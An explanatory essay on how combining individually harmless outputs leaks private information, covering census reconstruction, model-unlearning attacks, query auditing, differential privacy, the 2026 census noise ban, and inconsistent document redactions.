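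Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a reconstruction proves nothing if many others fit the same tables. He tested this on the 338 men aged 25 to 29 in one part of Laramie County, Wyoming. The published tables give exact ages for the area as a whole but only age ranges for each block. There are 308,880 ways to assign exact ages to just the 13 men who were Black and not Hispanic. Muralidhar built ten reconstructions of all 338 records and matched each to a hypothetical list of names. No record received the same name all ten times, and on average two reconstructions agreed on only 16% of names.

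This is a strong objection to any claim about exact ages. The Bureau's figures support it: only 46.6% of the reconstructed records matched the original census responses when exact age and all other characteristics had to match, compared with 91.9% when age only had to fall within a range. But all of Muralidhar's reconstructions give the same number of men aged 25 to 29 in each block. If a block has only one, an observer who knows his approximate age can find his record without knowing his exact age. Race and ethnicity are also fixed in the 97 million records that the later study counts as exact. The objection therefore applies much less to that study, which matches people by age range where necessary.

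The other criticism is that guessing works about as well. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) compared the reconstruction with randomly assigned ages and sexes plus a simple rule for race, and found little difference. Ruggles concluded that reconstructed records match real people by chance. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) predicted that everyone belongs to the majority race or ethnicity of their block. Francis called this a "non-attack" because census data is supposed to let people make such inferences.

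The national totals support the critics. When Abowd and colleagues matched the reconstruction to lists of names bought from commercial data companies, 41.2% of the matches were correct. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block did better, at 45.9%. With a perfect list of names, the reconstruction was correct 77.9% of the time and guessing 76.6%.

The study responds that totals are the wrong measure, because a correct inference isn't always a breach of privacy. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people identified as white in 2020. An observer could guess that a particular resident is white, and would make the same guess if she had never filled in a census form. Her privacy suffers only if her own response helps the observer make the inference. This is the test of marginal contribution applied to one person's data instead of one output.

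Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people for whom guessing usually fails. They were people in perfectly rebuilt blocks who differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity and had no one else of their sex and age range in the block. The census had 3.36 million of them. With a perfect list of names, the reconstruction produced a match for 2.42 million and was right about 2.30 million, or 95.2% of the matches. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity was right for 2.5%, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right for 20.2%, so chance can't explain the reconstruction's accuracy.

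The result is still narrower than the headline figure of 97 million people suggests. The researchers used confidential census responses to decide who belonged to this group, while an outsider would have to rely on the reconstruction. Commercial lists of names also matched the census poorly, with only 37.1% of records agreeing on a person's block, sex and age range. The study's 95.4% success rate for commercial data leaves out people whom the lists placed in the wrong block. An actual attacker would have made many more mistakes and would not always have known which matches were wrong.

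Abowd and colleagues say they chose race and ethnicity, which may not seem very secret, as an illustration. They suggest that other census tables could reveal whether a child is adopted or whether a household has more people than its lease allows. They didn't test this, but they did establish that a large set of tables, each of which the Bureau had considered safe, contained millions of the individual records it had meant to keep confidential.

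### Recommendation lists that change

The census tables came out once, but many websites constantly update their public statistics, such as an online shop's lists of items that "customers also bought". Each list summarises the behaviour of many people, names none of them, and changes a little as new purchases come in.

In *"You Might Also Like"* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed that these changes can reveal what one customer did. Suppose a woman has publicly reviewed five obscure books. One week, a guide to personal bankruptcy appears or moves up on the lists for several of those books at once. The most likely explanation may be that someone who owns all five has just bought the guide, and very few people own all five. The researchers tested such inferences with public data from Hunch, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Amazon. They only had to watch the lists over time and know some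 of a customer's earlier choices, without breaking into anything or creating false accounts.

Unlike the payroll subtraction, this yields only a probable answer. Bestsellers reveal little about any one buyer, because thousands of people buy them and one more purchase hardly changes the list. People with unusual tastes are more exposed, like the people in the census who differed from their neighbours.

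### Comparing two versions of a model

A trained machine-learning model is also a summary of data, and developers regularly replace one version with another. An average can serve as the simplest possible model. In an example from OpenDP, the incomes of 1,000 people in California average $34,380.08. Without the first person on the list, the average is $34,414.50. Both averages correspond to a total of about $34,380,084, so that person's income was zero.

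Now suppose the person had asked for their data to be deleted, and the publisher had recalculated the average without it. The new average would contain no trace of that income, but the deletion would let anyone who had kept the old average calculate the income by comparing the two. Nobody could have done this from the old average alone.

The same effect occurs in real models. Removing someone's data from a trained model is called *machine unlearning*, and the most thorough method is to train the model again without that data. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether someone who can query both versions can tell that a particular record was used to train the first but not the second. In several cases, comparing the two versions worked better than the standard way of detecting a record from the original model alone. The improvement was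 largest for models that had learned general patterns instead of memorising their training data, although such models usually leak least. Returning only the model's final answer, without its confidence, reduced the leak.

Knowing that someone's record was deleted can be harmful in itself, for instance if everyone in the data was a patient at one clinic. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the deleted record can also be recovered. The recovery was nearly perfect for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Every record pulls the line slightly towards itself, so the way the line moves after a deletion depends on what was deleted. The attack also worked, less exactly, on some more complicated models and on images. The observer needs the model's internal numbers from before and after the deletion,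 along with some similar public data, and little else can have changed in between. If a company deleted 500 people's records at once, the observer would see only their combined effect, as with the two employees who left the payroll firm in the same month.

Language models are harder to compare than regression lines, but the differences between two versions can still reveal information about the training data. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020) looked for phrases that became much more probable after an update. These phrases revealed a surprising amount about the text that the developers had added. The models they studied were tiny by current standards, and an update to a large commercial model may change so much at once that one person's contribution is hard to isolate.

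Unlearning makes the comparison easier because it changes the training data in one deliberate place. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied language models retrained from scratch without certain texts. They used the differences between the old and new versions to help recover the removed text, which in some cases doubled the success rate. The results show that even complete retraining, which many researchers treat as the gold standard, protects the deleted text only from people who don't have the old model. The tests used standard unlearning datasets and simulated medical diagnoses, so they don't show how often real patients' data would be at risk.

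Whether anyone still has the old version depends largely on how the developer released it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off the old version when it launches the new one, although users may have saved some of the old version's answers. If a developer published the model for download, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

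## Refusing queries or adding noise

Database researchers have developed two main defences against attacks by subtraction. The first is to record every question and refuse any that would reveal private information when combined with earlier answers. The second is to add a small random error to each answer, chosen so that even a large set of answers reveals only a limited amount about any one person.

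### Checking each question against the history

The first defence is *query auditing*, in which a program compares each new question with all earlier questions and answers. It would count the people in a medical database who carry the sickle cell trait, then refuse to count the carriers not named X, because the difference between the two counts would reveal whether X is a carrier. Unlike a per-output classifier, it checks directly for combined harm, and the answers it gives are exact. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* lists "maximum information" as an advantage of the method.

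The difficulty is recognising which question completes a disclosure. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give three equations, applied here to four patients. A database reveals that exactly one of Ann, Ben and Dev has a certain condition, exactly one of Ben and Cara has it, and exactly one of Ann and Cara has it. Ann and Ben must have the same status, because each has the opposite status to Cara. They can't both have the condition, or the first count would be at least two. So neither has it, while Cara and Dev do. No two of these answers would have been enough to determine anyone's status.

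If the three answers were sums of money instead of counts of patients, many different amounts would fit them. A program can quickly check whether sums of ordinary numbers fix anyone's value, using the algebra for simultaneous equations. Yes-or-no data is harder because every unknown has to be exactly 0 or 1. In 2000, Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that deciding whether a set of counts fixes anyone's yes-or-no value is *coNP-hard*. No method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false because it would make every puzzle with a quickly checkable solution quick to solve. The auditing program already knows one solution, the real data, but it must determine whether any other solution gives a particular person a different value. With 100 patients there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to rule out, and shortcuts don't always help.

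This result covers the worst case, and many real sets of questions are easier. A program can also use a cautious test that checks whether every patient has a counterpart with the opposite status who appears in exactly the same questions. If so, swapping their statuses would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal either patient's status. A program that stops answering when the test fails prevents anyone from working out a patient's status from the answers, but it also refuses some harmless questions.

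### When a refusal reveals the secret

Even a fast and accurate auditing program can leak information. Suppose a payroll database answers questions about the highest salary in a group, but refuses whenever the answer would reveal somebody's exact salary. An observer asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cara, and learns that it is $9,000 a month. The observer then asks for the highest salary among Ann and Ben.

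If Ann or Ben earns $9,000, the answer is $9,000 again. That doesn't reveal which of them earns it, so the program can answer. If neither does, the answer would be lower, which would prove that Cara earns $9,000, so the program refuses. An observer who knows the program's rule can therefore conclude from the refusal that Cara earns $9,000.

Shmatikov gives a similar example, due to Nissim, in which three numbers add up to 15 and the program then refuses to reveal the largest. If the largest were more than 5, several sets of numbers would fit and the program could have answered safely, so the refusal shows that all three numbers are 5.

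A refusal can also leave two possibilities open until a later answer rules one out. Suppose exam marks run from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed, and a program refuses any answer that would narrow someone's mark to a range of one point. It refuses to give the total for Ann and Ben. Their marks must both be between 0 and 1, or both between 99 and 100, because any other total would leave a wider range. The program then reveals that Ben's and Cara's marks total 50. This looks harmless if the program checks only its past answers. But Ben can't have 99 points, so he and Ann both scored at most 1, and Cara scored between 49 and 50. The program should have counted its refusal as an output when deciding whether to reveal the second total.

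### Refusals that the asker could predict

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes stopping this leak with a *simulatable* auditing program, which decides whether to refuse using only the earlier questions, the earlier answers and the new question. The observer knows all of these and could run the same program, so a refusal reveals nothing the observer couldn't already work out.

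In the salary example, the program considers every set of salaries consistent with a maximum of $9,000 for the three employees. In some of them, only Cara earns that much, and an answer about Ann and Ben would reveal her salary. The program therefore refuses to answer, regardless of the true salaries. This keeps Cara's salary private, but the observer also gets no answer when one would be harmless, such as when Ann is the one earning $9,000.

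With yes-or-no data, a simulatable auditing program that had to prevent every conceivable disclosure with certainty would refuse the first question anyone asked. Any count might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it has the condition. An ordinary auditing program can check the true count to rule this out, but a simulatable one can't. Kenthapadi and colleagues also studied a weaker standard, under which a disclosure means a large change in the probability that someone's value lies in some narrow range.

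Even careful refusals leave two other problems. The program accounts for its own earlier answers but not for side information, so it may reveal the combined salary of Ann, Ben and Cara to someone who already knows what Ann and Ben earn. It also has to treat all its users as a single observer in case they share answers, so one analyst's idle questions can make it refuse another analyst's important question months later.

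### A promise about one person's data

The second defence began with the question of what privacy a database should guarantee. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius suggested that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork explains why no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose someone knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals the average height of Lithuanian women, that person can work out Turing's height, even though Turing isn't in the database.

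A database's operator can more realistically promise that any one person's data will make little difference. Surveys with embarrassing questions have long used a simple version of this idea, called *randomised response*. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second toss determines the answer. Someone who has taken drugs will answer "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't will do so 25% of the time. A "yes" is three times as likely from the first person as from the second, but it doesn't prove that the respondent has taken drugs. The researcher can still estimate the total. If 35% of a large group answer "yes", the true share is about 20%.

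*Differential privacy* makes a limit on this ratio the requirement for any release of data. Let K be a procedure that uses randomness to produce an output from a database. It is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

Including one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. That limit is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 when ε is 1. Suppose an insurer consults published statistics before accepting customers, and would have a 5% chance of rejecting a particular woman if the statistics left out her data. Including her data could raise that chance to at most 5.5% when ε is 0.1, or 13.6% when ε is 1.

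Publishing an exact count fails the test. If the true count is 120, the probability of publishing 119 is zero, but it becomes 100% when one carrier leaves the database. Publishing a small random sample of real records also fails. The probability that a person's record appears in the sample may be very small, but it is zero if the person isn't in the database, and zero times any multiplier is still zero.

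### Subtracting two noisy counts

The *Laplace mechanism* is a standard way of meeting the requirement for numerical answers. It starts from the question's *sensitivity*, Δ, which is the most that one person's record could change the true answer. For a count, Δ is 1. The mechanism then adds a random number x, with a probability density proportional to

e^(−ε|x|/Δ).

The most likely error is therefore zero, and larger errors are less likely in both directions. Changing one person's record moves the centre of this distribution by at most Δ, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. For a count with ε = 1, 63% of answers are within 1 of the truth and 95% are within 3.

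Suppose Mr X is one of 120 carriers of the sickle cell trait in a database, and an observer again asks for the number of carriers with and without him. If the database adds fresh noise to each answer, at an ε of 1 per answer, it might return 121.3 and 119.6 instead of 120 and 119.

The difference is now 1.7. If Mr X is a carrier, noise contributed 0.7 of this, and if he isn't, it contributed all 1.7. Both amounts are ordinary, because the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2. The result is about 1.7 times as likely if Mr X is a carrier as if he isn't, so an observer who began with even odds should now put the probability that he is at about 63%. If he is a carrier, the second answer would still come out higher than the first in more than a quarter of cases, wrongly suggesting that he isn't.

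An observer who knew everyone's status except Mr X's could do somewhat better by ignoring the second answer and comparing the first with 119 and 120. But Mr X's record affects only the first answer, so the guarantee limits any change in the odds to a factor of 2.7. An observer who starts from even odds can't become more than 73% confident from these two answers, whatever else they know.

### How the budget runs out

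The observer could ask again and average the answers, as in the earlier attacks. Differential privacy limits what this reveals by counting the privacy loss from every answer, whether or not the question is recognised as a repeat. If one answer has a privacy loss of at most ε₁ and another has a loss of at most ε₂, the two together have a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This property is called *composition*.

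Because the noise is independent, the probability of two particular answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one person's record can multiply the first probability by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can multiply the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The proof also works if the observer chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, because the second bound holds for any question the observer chooses.

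A related property, *post-processing*, means that no calculation an observer does on the answers can weaken the guarantee unless it uses more of the private data. This applies to subtraction, averaging and even the most sophisticated reconstruction software.

A database owner can therefore set a *privacy budget*, a total ε for all answers together, and stop answering when it runs out. If the owner fixes the cost of each question in advance, the stopping point doesn't depend on anyone's data. That final refusal reveals nothing, as with simulatable auditing. With a total budget of 1 divided equally among a number of counts, the Laplace mechanism gives these results:

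| Counts answered | ε for each count | Error that 95% of answers stay within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 |

For a true count of 120, the answers become useless somewhere between the second and third rows, while an error of 300 hardly matters if the true count is 120,000. An observer who uses the whole budget to ask one question 100 times gets an average with a standard error of about 14, compared with about 1.4 if they had used it all to ask once.

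Database owners can add less noise than the table shows. A whole histogram needs no more noise in each bar than a single count does, because one person's record affects only one bar. Under a common variant of the definition, which allows the bound to fail with a tiny probability, written δ, the noise needs to grow only with roughly the square root of the number of questions.

Dinur and Nissim proved that noise much smaller than √n fails to protect a database of n people once an observer asks enough random questions. Dwork recounts that the first algorithms in this line of work used noise smaller than √n but answered far fewer than n questions. Differential privacy is subject to the theorem's limit and gives the database's owner a way to stay within it.

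### A limit set before the first answer

A per-output classifier fails on the payroll totals because each total is harmless on its own. Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous combination, because it limits the probability of every possible set of answers before the first question arrives. It also doesn't need a list of what observers already know, since that knowledge can't change how the database chooses its noise.

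Older definitions of safe data lack this property. One is *k-anonymity*, which requires each person in a published table to have the same identifying details as at least k − 1 others. Suppose one hospital's table places a man in a group whose members all have diabetes or HIV, and another's places him in a group whose members all have asthma or HIV. Both tables can be k-anonymous, but someone who knows that he appears in both, with the same illness, can infer that he has HIV. Near and He (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Databases*, call differential privacy the first rigorous approach in which the protection of separate releases adds up in a known way.

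The guarantee depends on choosing the amount of noise without tailoring it to the real data. *Individual differential privacy*, a weaker definition, protects only the actual database and those one record away from it. This permits much less noise, because the owner can calculate how much one person's record matters in the real data instead of in the worst case. *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Protivash, Durrell and colleagues, 2024) showed that an observer can use the definition's recommended mechanism to reconstruct any dataset of more than two people, however small its stated ε. Some of the paper's queries revealed more with the protection than they would have without it. The flaw is that the amount of noise depends on the secret data, as the decision to refuse did in ordinary auditing.

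### What noise can't protect

The most obvious drawback of adding noise is that it makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. An error of three hardly matters when counting a city's residents, but it is serious when counting twelve people on one street. Adding more people to the database doesn't help researchers who want to know about that street.

Differential privacy also doesn't determine what ε should be. At an ε of 1, an observer who was 50% certain of a fact can become at most 73% certain. At 5, the limit is 99.3%. These are worst cases, and actual observers may learn much less. But a database can satisfy the definition while guaranteeing almost no privacy, so the label "differentially private" is uninformative without the value of ε.

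The promise covers one person's data, so it weakens for groups. For a household of five, an ε of 1 becomes 5. It also doesn't hide general facts about a population, since those are what researchers want to learn. Near and He imagine a study finding that everyone over 50 enjoys tennis, from which a reader infers that a particular 52-year-old does too. If the study instead found that people over 50 file more insurance claims, the 52-year-old might pay more for insurance. Her premium would have gone up whether or not she took part in the study, so differential privacy doesn't count this as a loss of her privacy.

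If two analysts with separate privacy budgets of 1 collude by sharing their answers, they have a combined budget of 2. The data owner can avoid this by giving all analysts a single joint budget, but then they compete for it, as they do under auditing. Privacy losses also add up when separate organisations release data about the same people, but usually nobody tracks the total.

Finally, some outputs are useless once noise is added. A count that is off by two is still informative, but a contract with randomly altered clauses no longer states what the parties agreed to, and a security update has to contain the exact instructions that repair the flaw. The definition also assumes that the secret belongs to one record among many. If a document exists only to describe one secret plan, hiding the plan's influence on the output leaves nothing to publish.

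### The dispute over the US census

The US Census Bureau made the most prominent use of differential privacy, in publishing the 2020 census. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping records between places, but its own reconstruction experiments then persuaded it that this was unsafe. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes that the Bureau compared several replacements and chose the one that kept the statistics most useful while preventing the reconstruction attack. It also chose its settings to keep the statistics useful with an acceptable level of protection, not to obtain a strong mathematical guarantee.

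In 2021 the Census Bureau set the budget for people's records in the data used to draw electoral districts at an ε of 17.14, with a tiny δ. The multiplier e^ε is about 28 million, so the formal limit on what a worst-case observer could learn is close to meaningless. The noise may still have been effective, because the Bureau spread the budget over many tables and areas, and the count for one small block could still be wrong by several people. But the case for the 2020 system rests more on how it performs against realistic attacks than on the theorem.

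Many users of the data disliked the result. Desfontaines accepts that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those for 2010, and adds that the errors were much more visible than those from swapping. In 2022 a group of prominent economists and statisticians called on the Bureau to stop using the method. Protivash and colleagues note that the group thought mechanisms of the kind used in individual differential privacy "may be sensible" as an alternative, though it worried that even these might reduce accuracy too much.

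The Bureau had still planned to use differential privacy in 2030, but on 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Bureau, prohibited it. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans all "noise infusion", meaning methods that add random values to data. The preferred protection is now *coarsening*, which includes rounding, grouping and using ranges. *Suppression*, the withholding of figures, is allowed as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban extends to record swapping and synthetic data but not to statistics that are already public.

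The argument for the order is that official statistics should above all be accurate, and that deliberate errors undermine trust in them. The Data Foundation, which promotes the use of data in policymaking, acknowledges in its explainer that how much privacy risk to accept in return is partly a political decision. But the order leaves the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality in place, so the Bureau must either achieve similar protection with fewer tools or publish less.

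Coarsening makes each figure look safer but doesn't control what the figures reveal together. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), an open letter with many co-signatories, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing a single business, the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two businesses. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two businesses in North Bend employ 42 people, the two in South Bend employ 28, the two breweries employ 50, and the two bottlers employ 20. These four totals don't determine the size of any business.

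Now suppose the Bureau adds a total for the two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, which employ 38 people. The totals for North Bend, for brewing and for public companies add up to 130. That sum counts the North Bend brewery three times and every other business once. Subtracting the county's 70 beer workers leaves 60, which is twice the brewery's staff, so the brewery employs 30 people. Subtracting 30 from each of the three totals gives the other three figures.

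Rounding doesn't solve the problem either. If 123 people have a trait, and 122 do when Mr X is left out, rounding to the nearest five gives 125 and 120. An observer who compares the two figures can be certain that he has the trait. Dinur and Nissim's theorem applies to any answers close to the truth, whether the error comes from random noise or rounding. The Census Bureau can still protect people with coarsening and suppression if it publishes few enough figures and examines them together, but users would lose much of the detail they want. The Bureau expects the greatest loss for small areas and small population groups.

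Dwork helped invent differential privacy, so she is not a neutral judge of a ban on it. The letter also attributes the order to politics. It cites the Center for Renewing America, founded by Russell Vought, now the White House budget director. The group had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship from the census. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish data that identifies individuals' answers, so the method is meant to have that effect. Hardy (2026) reported in *Counted* in October that Vought's office was reviewing the addition of a citizenship question to the 2030 census.

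Other objections concern how the department made the change. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) describes a session where participants complained that an internal order had bypassed the public consultation and expert review that usually precede a change of method on this scale.

As of late 2026, the ban is still in force, and differential privacy is excluded from the 2030 census. The Census Bureau has not yet chosen a replacement. It plans to release a trial set of statistics for public comment in mid-2027 and to move the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, fully to permitted methods by 2029.

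## Two redacted copies of one document

An agency protects the secrets in a report by *redacting* it, which means a reviewer blacks out the sensitive passages before the agency releases the rest. The agency can't add random errors instead, because the report would then misstate what happened. Redaction works less well when two reviewers redact the same report separately.

Suppose an inspector's report on a care home contains the sentence "Ruth Hale told me that the manager had falsified the drug records." One reviewer hides the name so that nobody can retaliate against the source. A reviewer at another office hides everything after "told me" because the accusation is unproven, so that copy shows only that Hale spoke to the inspector, as all the staff did. Each copy is acceptable alone, but a manager who gets both learns that Hale made the accusation.

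A reader with several copies can see every passage except those hidden in all of them. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of hiding a borderline passage, independently of the others. The passage stays hidden 80% of the time if the agency releases one copy, 64% if it releases two, and 26% if it releases six. Real reviewers follow similar rules, so their decisions aren't independent and the chance falls more slowly. Still, releasing another copy can never make a passage safer, however careful its reviewer is.

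Differences between copies can also reveal what a reviewer chose to hide. Suppose the care home report ends with a list of the 30 people the inspector interviewed. One copy includes the whole list, and one name is redacted in another. Neither list is damaging on its own, but comparing them identifies the person the reviewer wanted to protect. The reader still has to guess why the name was redacted, and may guess wrong.

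Faulty redaction is a different problem, in which a single file still contains the text beneath its black boxes. The National Security Archive (2019) gives the example of a consultant's 2002 report on racial diversity in the US Justice Department. The department blacked out large parts of it, but removing the electronic boxes exposed the text. Someone checking that file alone could have found the fault. In the care home example, both files are properly redacted, but each contains the words missing from the other.

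### Why reviewers disagree

Anyone can ask for US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Several agencies may hold copies of the same document, and each agency sends its copy to its own reviewers.

*The Problem of Redaction* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a real case much like the care home. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, requested papers from the Department of Energy in 2008 and again in 2010, and received the same 1970 memo both times. The memo contains two excerpts from the government's guides to what is classified. One copy hid the lower excerpt and the other hid the upper, so he could read both.

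Wellerstein suspects that both excerpts were borderline. Some entries in the guides give exact figures and others cover whole fields of study, so two people can apply the same guide differently. Even if they agree that a fact is secret, they must decide how much of the surrounding text to hide, since a stray word may reveal whether the secret is one thing or several. Wellerstein sees mismatches as natural when individuals make these decisions. He prefers fast releases, even if they are arbitrary, to slow and cautious ones.

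Researchers have long used the mismatches. Chuck Hansen, who collected documents on nuclear weapons, stapled together differently redacted copies of the same page, sometimes five or more. He also used many such copies to assemble a fuller version of the physicist Hans Bethe's 1952 history of the hydrogen bomb programme.

The National Security Archive has published hundreds of inconsistent redactions. One is of a memo on whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide. In 2003 the State Department released the memo without its final paragraph, citing national security. In 2007 another official at the department restored that paragraph but hid a passage on the first page that expressed doubts about the death toll. Together, the two copies contain the whole memo. In 2012 a presidential library restored the first page but hid the final paragraph again, although the complete text had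 been public since 2001.

A single reviewer can also be inconsistent. One White House official reviewed an electronic message twice within weeks and deleted different parts each time. Both times, he classified what he deleted as Secret, a label for information whose release would seriously damage national security.

The US government also released two redacted versions of a court declaration by the warden of its prison at Guantanamo Bay, about a month apart. The declaration defended searches of detainees who wanted to meet their lawyers, and the government argued that publishing it in full would help enemies attack the prison. Techdirt's *US Releases Redacted Document Twice… With Different Redactions*, which draws on Jason Leopold's reporting for Al Jazeera, compares the two. Each version showed some text that the other hid. The earlier one hid a word describing the searches and a phrase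 about how guards restrained detainees. The later one hid passages about toilet breaks and about moving detainees during lawyers' visits.

If the government was right about the danger, these copies may have been safe separately and harmful together. But much of the hidden text looks harmless, and some of it only made the searches sound less intrusive. Many of the Archive's examples also look harmless. In 2003, a censor removed the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet's favourite drink from a biographical note that had been public in full since 1999. A redaction is therefore weak evidence that the hidden text is important. This weakens the case for so much secrecy and makes comparing copies less useful to an adversary looking for real secrets.

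### The Epstein files

Mismatches did more damage in early 2026, when the hidden text included the names of victims of sexual abuse. On 30 January the Justice Department released more than three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial. A new law required the department to publish the files with as few redactions as possible while protecting the victims. The department had 500 people reviewing the pages.

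In *Powerful people, random redactions*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, Fowler and Diaz (2026) found many duplicates in the collection, some with different redactions. One Justice Department presentation appears six times, with different information blocked out in each version. It sets out the cases against Epstein and his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell, and covers alleged victims as well as powerful people accused of misconduct. By comparing the six versions, a reader can recover everything except what is blocked out in all of them.

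Associated Press reporters found names that the department had hidden in one version of a file but left visible in another, according to the AP's story in The Standard. They also found faulty redactions that left text readable within a single file. Lawyers told a New York judge that the department's errors had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down".

Most of these exposed names are ordinary redaction errors. A document that names a victim is usually harmful on its own, and a better check of that document could have caught the name. But a second copy that hides the name can add to the harm. A stranger may see nothing notable about a name in a long email thread until they find it blacked out in another copy, which suggests that the department was protecting that person.

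The department's error figures don't capture this, because a count of single pages leaves out any page that identifies someone only when a reader combines it with another. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche first put the errors at 0.001% of the material. The department then told NPR that 0.1% of the released pages contained victims' identifying information, which Fowler and Diaz note would mean more than 3,000 pages.

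### The jigsaw in court

US law deals with combined harm mainly through the *mosaic doctrine*, which lets an agency withhold a harmless-looking item if it could help someone piece together a secret. In *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), a federal appeals court wrote that a piece of intelligence, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, may help to place others "even when the individual piece is not of obvious importance in itself." The Supreme Court quoted this passage with approval five years later.

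FBI Director William Webster used it too, in a 1982 article describing a test the bureau called Operation Mosaic. The D.C. Circuit's *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) recounts his warning that people could combine innocuous records released at different times, or add what they already knew.

The 2009 executive order on classified information has a narrower rule on compilations, under which the combination must reveal a connection that itself needs secrecy. Courts had accepted the general idea by 1982, when the Army won the right to withhold its list of combat unit ratings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982) reports that the court rejected the argument that requesters could get around the list's secrecy, partly because the Army assured the court that it would quickly detect any attempt. Without such detection, a group of people could still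 assemble the list by each asking for one rating.

A reviewer can use the doctrine to justify hiding a passage, but it doesn't require the next reviewer to hide the same one. Once an agency has released a passage in one copy, hiding it in another may only draw attention to it.

### Hiding a few records among thousands

A long lawsuit over FBI records tested the limits of the mosaic idea. Ryan Shapiro, along with journalists and nonprofit groups, asked the bureau for documents on how it had handled nearly a hundred earlier records requests. The documents included *search slips*, on which FBI analysts list the files they have searched.

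The judge in the case, Randolph Moss, used an invented example to explain why this worried the FBI. Susan suspects that her associate John is an informant, so she requests all the FBI's records about him. If the FBI refuses because of an ongoing investigation, she learns that there is one. The law therefore allows the FBI to answer that it has no records. But Susan can then request the search slip for her own request. The FBI can't deny that the slip exists, because it routinely creates them. Even a redacted slip would probably reveal that there was a file on John, and, as with the salary database, a refusal would also tip her off.

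The FBI responded by withholding every search slip from the previous 25 years that concerned a request for investigative files. This resembles simulatable auditing, since a refusal that doesn't depend on the secret reveals nothing about it, but it also means refusing many harmless requests. In the latest year with figures, the Justice Department had used its power to deny the existence of records in response to 145 requests, or 0.23% of those it processed.

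In *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that the problem was serious but rejected the FBI's policy. The law requires agencies to release any record that no exemption covers, and the FBI conceded that the vast majority of the slips were unprotected. It wanted to withhold these slips to "amass a haystack in which to hide" the sensitive ones, and did not claim that the unprotected slips were dangerous in combination.

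A harmless record can be withheld for two reasons: it contributes to a secret, or its absence provides cover. A piece of a mosaic adds something to the picture, so an observer without it knows less. Most of the FBI's slips would fail this test of marginal contribution, because they contributed nothing to any secret and withholding them would only have provided cover.

The FBI appealed parts of the ruling but dropped the appeal in November 2017, so that appeal produced no decision on the policy. Two later appeals rulings with similar names come from other lawsuits by Shapiro. The 2019 ruling concerns his request for the FBI's own files on Operation Mosaic. The other, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2022), concerns records on the animal rights movement. Both rulings mainly addressed whether the FBI had adequately explained its searches, and neither decided whether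 the mosaic doctrine is sound.

By the time it dropped the appeal, the FBI had already won on a narrower claim. In *Ryan Noah Shapiro, et al. v. United States Department of Justice*, which Moss decided in March 2017, the bureau asked to withhold only the paperwork behind 42 "no records" answers to Shapiro. Many of Shapiro's requests concerned connected people and groups, and he had filed another 260 about animal rights extremism. The FBI argued that, given those requests, the paperwork as a whole could show where its investigations were strong and where they were weak, though it didn't argue that the paperwork for any one answer would reveal its methods. Moss agreed, and noted the FBI's point that the risk would be the same whoever requested the paperwork.

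The FBI was less successful when it wouldn't give details. It wanted to hide file numbers, which contain codes for the type of investigation and the local office that opened it. It argued that someone with enough of these numbers could draw a "heat map" of where the bureau was most active and commit crimes elsewhere. Moss accepted this in principle but asked how long ago the investigations had closed, because at least one had ended more than 25 years earlier. None of the fifteen declarations the FBI filed during the case answered that question.

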